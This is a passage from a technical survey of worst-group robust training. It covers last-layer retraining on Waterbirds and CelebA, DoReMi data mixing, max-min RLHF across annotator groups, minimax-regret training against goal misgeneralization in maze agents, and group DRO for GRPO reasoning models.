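Later work found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues concluded that this apparent benefit came mostly from hidden differences in group balance. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. They also trained the ERM baseline on the held-out examples, so that retraining had no advantage from extra data. Retraining generally improved worst-group accuracy only when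 its data were better balanced than the original training data.

This also explains some earlier successes. On Waterbirds, researchers had taken the held-out images from the official validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had started from ERM networks trained with a poor method of class balancing, which left more room for improvement. Hill and colleagues found that retraining did help in that case, because class-balanced data could correct the effects of the poor method.

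Another method, automatic feature reweighting, balances the groups indirectly. Within each class, it gives a held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ has about 25 times the weight of one with $\hat p = 0.9$. If the loss is $1 - \hat p$, these weights maximize the weighted average loss over a Kullback–Leibler ball, but the learner computes them only once, from the ERM network.

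Exactly balanced groups do not always give the best worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues saw it fall on MultiNLI as the groups approached equal size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the balanced datasets in DFR and a related method with unbalanced ones of the same size, and both methods kept their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Using unbalanced datasets could reduce the cost of retraining when examples from the smallest group are expensive to collect.

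Retraining the last layer cannot help much if the earlier layers have not learned the right features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Choosing a model with few minority examples

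The standard Waterbirds experiments make model selection unusually easy. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation set, which gives roughly 140 waterbirds on land. A validation set with the same proportions as the training set would have about 14. If a network's true accuracy on this group is 90%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 2.5 points with 140 images and 8 points with 14. With 14 images, differences as small as the 3.4 points between upweighting and group DRO would be very hard to detect. Sagawa and colleagues warned that selection would be noisier with a skewed validation set.

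Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this harder case on image data. They used little data, made the spurious correlation very strong and kept it in the validation set. They found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection unreliable. They compared methods including DFR and group DRO, but applied group DRO to an already biased network instead of training with it from the start. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the network's decision. The tool had difficulty with complex features and very small groups.

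The most consistent method in their study was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered copies of the training images to break the spurious correlation. It changes the data instead of the weights, so the equivalence theorem does not apply to it. Bender co-invented the method, so the result needs independent confirmation.

The evidence for robust methods is weaker on broader benchmarks than on Waterbirds and CelebA. Delzer and Bender report mixed results, with ERM sometimes matching or beating newer methods. Zhai and colleagues cite two of these benchmarks as evidence that reweighting rarely helps in real applications, even with early stopping. One, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, concerns domain generalization, where the test data come from new environments. Such data can lie outside group DRO's uncertainty set, so a poor result there does not show that the method fails when only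 the group proportions change.

Recent comparisons are more explicit about which labels each method uses. *ProME* (2026), which proposes a method that trains without group labels, sorts the competing methods by whether they use group labels for training and for validation.

Label errors in the standard Waterbirds test data add further uncertainty, and Hill and colleagues did not correct them. Jo and colleagues repeated their experiments with corrected labels. Both group DRO and their own method then did better on the original minority group than on a minority group with different species, as one would expect.

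## Worst-case training of language models and reinforcement-learning agents

The experiments so far trained predictors on labelled examples, but researchers have also set up the same game for language models and reinforcement-learning agents. They first have to decide what the adversary may choose, what counts as a loss, and whether to subtract a benchmark from the loss.

| Application | Adversary's choices | Loss | Benchmark |
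|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing training text | sources of text | error in predicting the next word | loss of a reference model |
| Learning human preferences | groups of annotators | low reward | usually none |
| Training agents in simulated worlds | levels of a game | low return | best return possible in the level |
| Training models to reason | prompts of similar difficulty | training loss | none |

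### Mixing the training text

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in text from many sources. The Pile, a public dataset of 800 gigabytes, has 22 such *domains*, including web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, let an adversary choose their proportions:

1. Train a small reference model on the default proportions.
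2. Train a second small model, the proxy, by group DRO with the domains as groups. The loss on a domain is the proxy's excess over the reference model's loss, with negative values for single tokens set to zero.
3. Average the adversary's weights over all training steps.
4. Train a large model on text sampled in those proportions.

The subtraction keeps the adversary from favouring text that no model can predict well. In a test by Xie and colleagues with 280-million-parameter models, using the proxy's raw loss instead lowered average accuracy.

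With two small models of 280 million parameters, the adversary raised Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from 11% to 61% of the training mixture and cut arXiv papers from 11% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture was 6.5 points more accurate on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks than one trained on the default mixture, and it reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

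Step 4 relies on the equivalence between robust and weighted training, which need not hold for neural networks because their losses are not convex. The large model also belongs to a different model class than the proxy, and the least favourable weights depend on the class.

The paper includes a direct check, in which the proxy and the final model have the same size. In a convex problem with exact training and a unique minimizer, the two would be the same predictor. The table gives each model's average loss per token on the worst domain.

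| Parameters | Default mixture | Proxy | New model on averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

The larger proxy did worse than ordinary training, but its weights still helped slightly. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy performed poorly because it reweighted losses, while the final model sampled data in the new proportions. The two proxies also produced different weights. The larger one mostly raised the share of OpenWebText, another web collection, instead of Pile-CC.

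An exact solution of this game might not change the mixture. If the reference model minimizes the average loss at the default proportions and the proxy comes from the same model class, no proxy can have a lower loss on every domain. Matching the reference is therefore optimal, and the default proportions are a least favourable weighting.

DoReMi's benefit must therefore come from departures from this ideal, probably because the models had not finished learning. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on DoReMi's proportions had a lower loss than the default model on all 22 domains, including those whose share had fallen, which would be impossible if the default model were the best in its class for its own mixture. The new proportions seem to have made learning more efficient, rather than protecting one domain at the expense of another. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very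 unpredictable text both need few examples, while training on text in between also helps the model with other domains.

Later comparisons, mostly on smaller models, find more modest benefits. *DataFlex* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 6 billion tokens. DoReMi lowered its average loss per token from 3.409 to 3.358 and raised its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, from 25.17% to 25.62%. Random guessing gives 25%, so this gain means little. DoReMi also favoured domains with plenty of data, whereas a competing method gave more weight to small ones.

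*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) compared several methods for choosing data mixtures on models with 1 billion parameters. The paper's own method reached an average accuracy of 48.50%, compared with 48.22% for RegMix, the best earlier automated method. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture. In a second setting, the paper reports that DoReMi's weights oscillated during training and that its search took over 87 times as much computation as the new method.

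*TANDEM* (2026) found that its method performed about as well as the alternatives, including DoReMi, on a 160-million-parameter model with abundant data, and significantly better when data were scarce. *RegMix-D* (2026) criticizes DoReMi and RegMix for assuming that one mixture is best throughout training. Its method changes the mixture as training proceeds, and it surpassed RegMix with a quarter as many small models. DoReMi's adversary also changes its weights during training, but DoReMi then averages them, which discards the order of the changes.

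### Annotators who disagree

Developers often train a language model further on human judgements of its responses. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. A single reward model averages over annotators, so a minority's preferences may have little effect.

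*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ of annotators and looks for the *policy*, or distribution over responses, that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb E_\pi[r_u] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term penalizes moving away from the starting model, with strength $\beta$. The paper takes the rule from social choice theory, where egalitarians want to maximize the welfare of the worst-off. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains on the comparisons without a reward model, and the groups' weights appear in its gradient.

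*MPO* (2025) shows that minimizing a weighted-reward objective over the weights leads to the max-min objective. This equivalence is better justified than the one in DoReMi if the policy can be any distribution over responses. The objective is then concave in the policy, and the penalty makes the best policy for any given weights unique, so training on the minimizing weights gives the max-min policy. The objective is not concave in a network's parameters, so the guarantee does not carry over to actual training.

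Weighting the groups differently cannot remove a real conflict between their preferences. Suppose that group A gives response X a reward of 1 and response Y a reward of 0, while group B does the opposite. Ignoring the penalty, the max-min policy produces each response half the time, and both groups have an expected reward of 1/2. A language model can carry out this mixture directly because it already samples its responses. But each user still gets the unwanted response half the time. A compromise response with a reward of 0.6 for both groups would be better, if one exists. If the system can tell which group a user belongs to, it can avoid the conflict by giving each group the response it prefers.

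Another problem with raw rewards is that, in the usual model of comparisons, the data determine only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 2 to both of group B's rewards would explain its choices equally well, but group A would then always have the lower reward, and the max-min policy would always produce X. Regret avoids this problem because the added constant cancels when we subtract each group's reward from its best attainable reward.

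Regret still depends on the strength of the preferences. If B's rewards are 0 for X and 2 for Y, the max-min policy produces X with probability 2/3, which gives both groups an expected reward of 2/3. The minimax-regret policy produces X with probability 1/3, which gives both groups a regret of 2/3. Minimax regret thus favours the group with stronger preferences, whereas max-min reward favours the other group. In practice, the learned strength partly reflects how consistently annotators choose, so a group whose members disagree may appear to have weaker preferences.

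*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses regret to guard against errors in the learned reward. Its adversary may change the reward separately for each prompt, within a fixed distance of the estimate. The worst-case regret is therefore the average of the prompts' individual worst cases, much as adversarial risk averages over separately altered images. An adversary that chooses among groups of annotators is more restricted because its choice applies to all prompts. A group's losses on some prompts can then offset its gains on others.

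There is little evidence here that group weights alone help much. They helped little in Jian and Yang's experiment, although its groups were clusters of text rather than known groups of people.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns to increase its *return*, the total reward it collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. A mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when such an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. It resembles a classifier's reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

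In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) call a maze, or *level*, distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce the true return by more than some amount $C$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment, and suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1. They prove two theorems:

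- If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the highest average training return pursues the proxy goal everywhere. After deployment, its return is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.
- Every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any distribution of the available levels.

The first theorem holds because a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, which make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. If that share is 0.1%, training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum may leave the agent with the wrong goal, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

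The second theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. This is the earlier case in which one predictor is best for every group. ERM would also find that predictor if optimization were exact, but optimization is only approximate, which is why regret matters here.

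The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot tell which level it is in, because there may then be no single choice that is best everywhere, as in the two-group example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound for this unavoidable regret.

Maximizing the worst-case return does not give the same protection. If the cheese in one maze is behind solid walls, every policy has a return of zero there. An adversary who minimizes return can always choose this maze, and all policies then look equally good. Every policy also has zero regret in this maze, so an adversary who maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

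### Experiments in small mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three simulated grid worlds, varying the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one from 0.001% to 10%. In the first world, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to collect keys for their own sake.

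Researchers compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two methods that train on levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. One method, robust prioritized level replay, can only reuse levels it has already drawn. The other, ACCEL, also edits those levels to create similar ones.

With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner world, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and with some of the methods they did so at lower shares. The regret-based methods usually trained agents on distinguishing levels much more often than random sampling would have.

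The results depended heavily on the regret estimates. With the exact best return for every level, ACCEL was highly robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested. Researchers can calculate that return in a small maze, but rarely in a realistic environment. The practical version estimates it as the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. If the best possible return is 2.5 but the agent scores 1.5, its highest so far, the estimated regret is 0 when the true regret is 1.

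This error mattered most in the key world. The distinguishing levels there had many keys and few chests, so the agent was unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, and the method underestimated the agent's regret on them. ACCEL with these estimates did worse than both ordinary training and the simpler replay method. Editing levels seems to have worsened its results by making it more effective at finding the wrong levels.

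The adversary must also be able to reach the distinguishing levels. Replay fails if they never appear in training, and ACCEL could then prevent goal misgeneralization only if its edits could create them. The researchers also assume that the reward is correct in rare levels. If it is wrong there, an adversary that seeks out those levels may train the agent on the designer's mistake.

### Weighting prompts for reasoning models

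Reinforcement learning now also trains language models to solve mathematical problems. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model produces several responses to a prompt, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

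Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combined this method with group DRO. They sort prompts into difficulty groups by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts, and re-sort them as the model improves. The adversary gives each group a weight that grows exponentially with the group's recent average training loss, and these weights multiply the advantages.

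They tested a second method that varies the number of responses per prompt instead of the prompt weights, keeping the average number of responses fixed. The table gives the share of benchmark problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Model size | GRPO | Adversarial prompt weights | Varying number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74% | 55.68% | 56.14% |
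| 4 billion | 56.31% | 63.70% | 62.27% |
| 8 billion | 62.04% | 67.60% | 67.75% |

Both methods helped at every size, but these are average results on fairly small models. The similar gains from the second method suggest that worst-case weights are not essential. A smaller study on MATH, a set of competition problems, measured robustness more directly, and the weights raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. Panaganti and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and have not tested all the design choices separately.

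It is also unclear what the adversary maximizes. The advantages for a prompt's responses add up to zero however many of the responses are correct. If one of four is correct, for example, the advantages are about 1.73 for that response and −0.58 for each of the others. Until the model changes after producing the responses, the reward part of the average loss is therefore zero for both easy and hard prompts, and only a penalty for moving away from the starting model remains.

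*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) similarly objects that this loss can be a misleading measure of how well a model does on a task, so it adjusts the weights using task performance. Strict worst-task training then had the opposite problem, because nearly all the weight quickly moved to a single task. The paper treats the strict objective as the extreme case of a more general one.

Even with a correct measure of difficulty, the hardest prompts would not be useful, because if every response to a prompt is wrong, all the advantages are zero and multiplying them by a large weight changes nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that prompts whose responses all have the same reward are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. Early in training, the adversary of Panaganti and colleagues favoured prompts that were easier than average, which they call the learnable frontier. Favouring these prompts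 may help learning, but it does not protect the group with the lowest accuracy.

That group is also hard to protect because the groups are defined by success rate, so the lowest one has a low success rate whenever it contains any prompts. Prompts leave the group as the model improves on them, and those that remain may be impossible for the model or have a wrong answer in the answer key. An adversary that weighted prompts by raw failure rate would give these the most weight, much as freely chosen weights favour mislabelled examples.

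Selecting prompts by regret would exclude those that the model cannot solve, but measuring regret requires a benchmark. In *SPADE* (2026), one language model designs small synthetic games for another to solve, and the solver's result with a hint serves as the benchmark. The designer's reward depends on how much the hint improves the solver's result. A game that the solver wins without help has low regret, and so does one that it loses even with the hint. Training on these games improved the results of Qwen3 models of several sizes on separate reasoning and coding tests.

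The hint gives only a rough estimate of the best attainable result. If the hint is poor, a solvable game looks impossible and its estimated regret is near zero. The same kind of error misled ACCEL in the key world.
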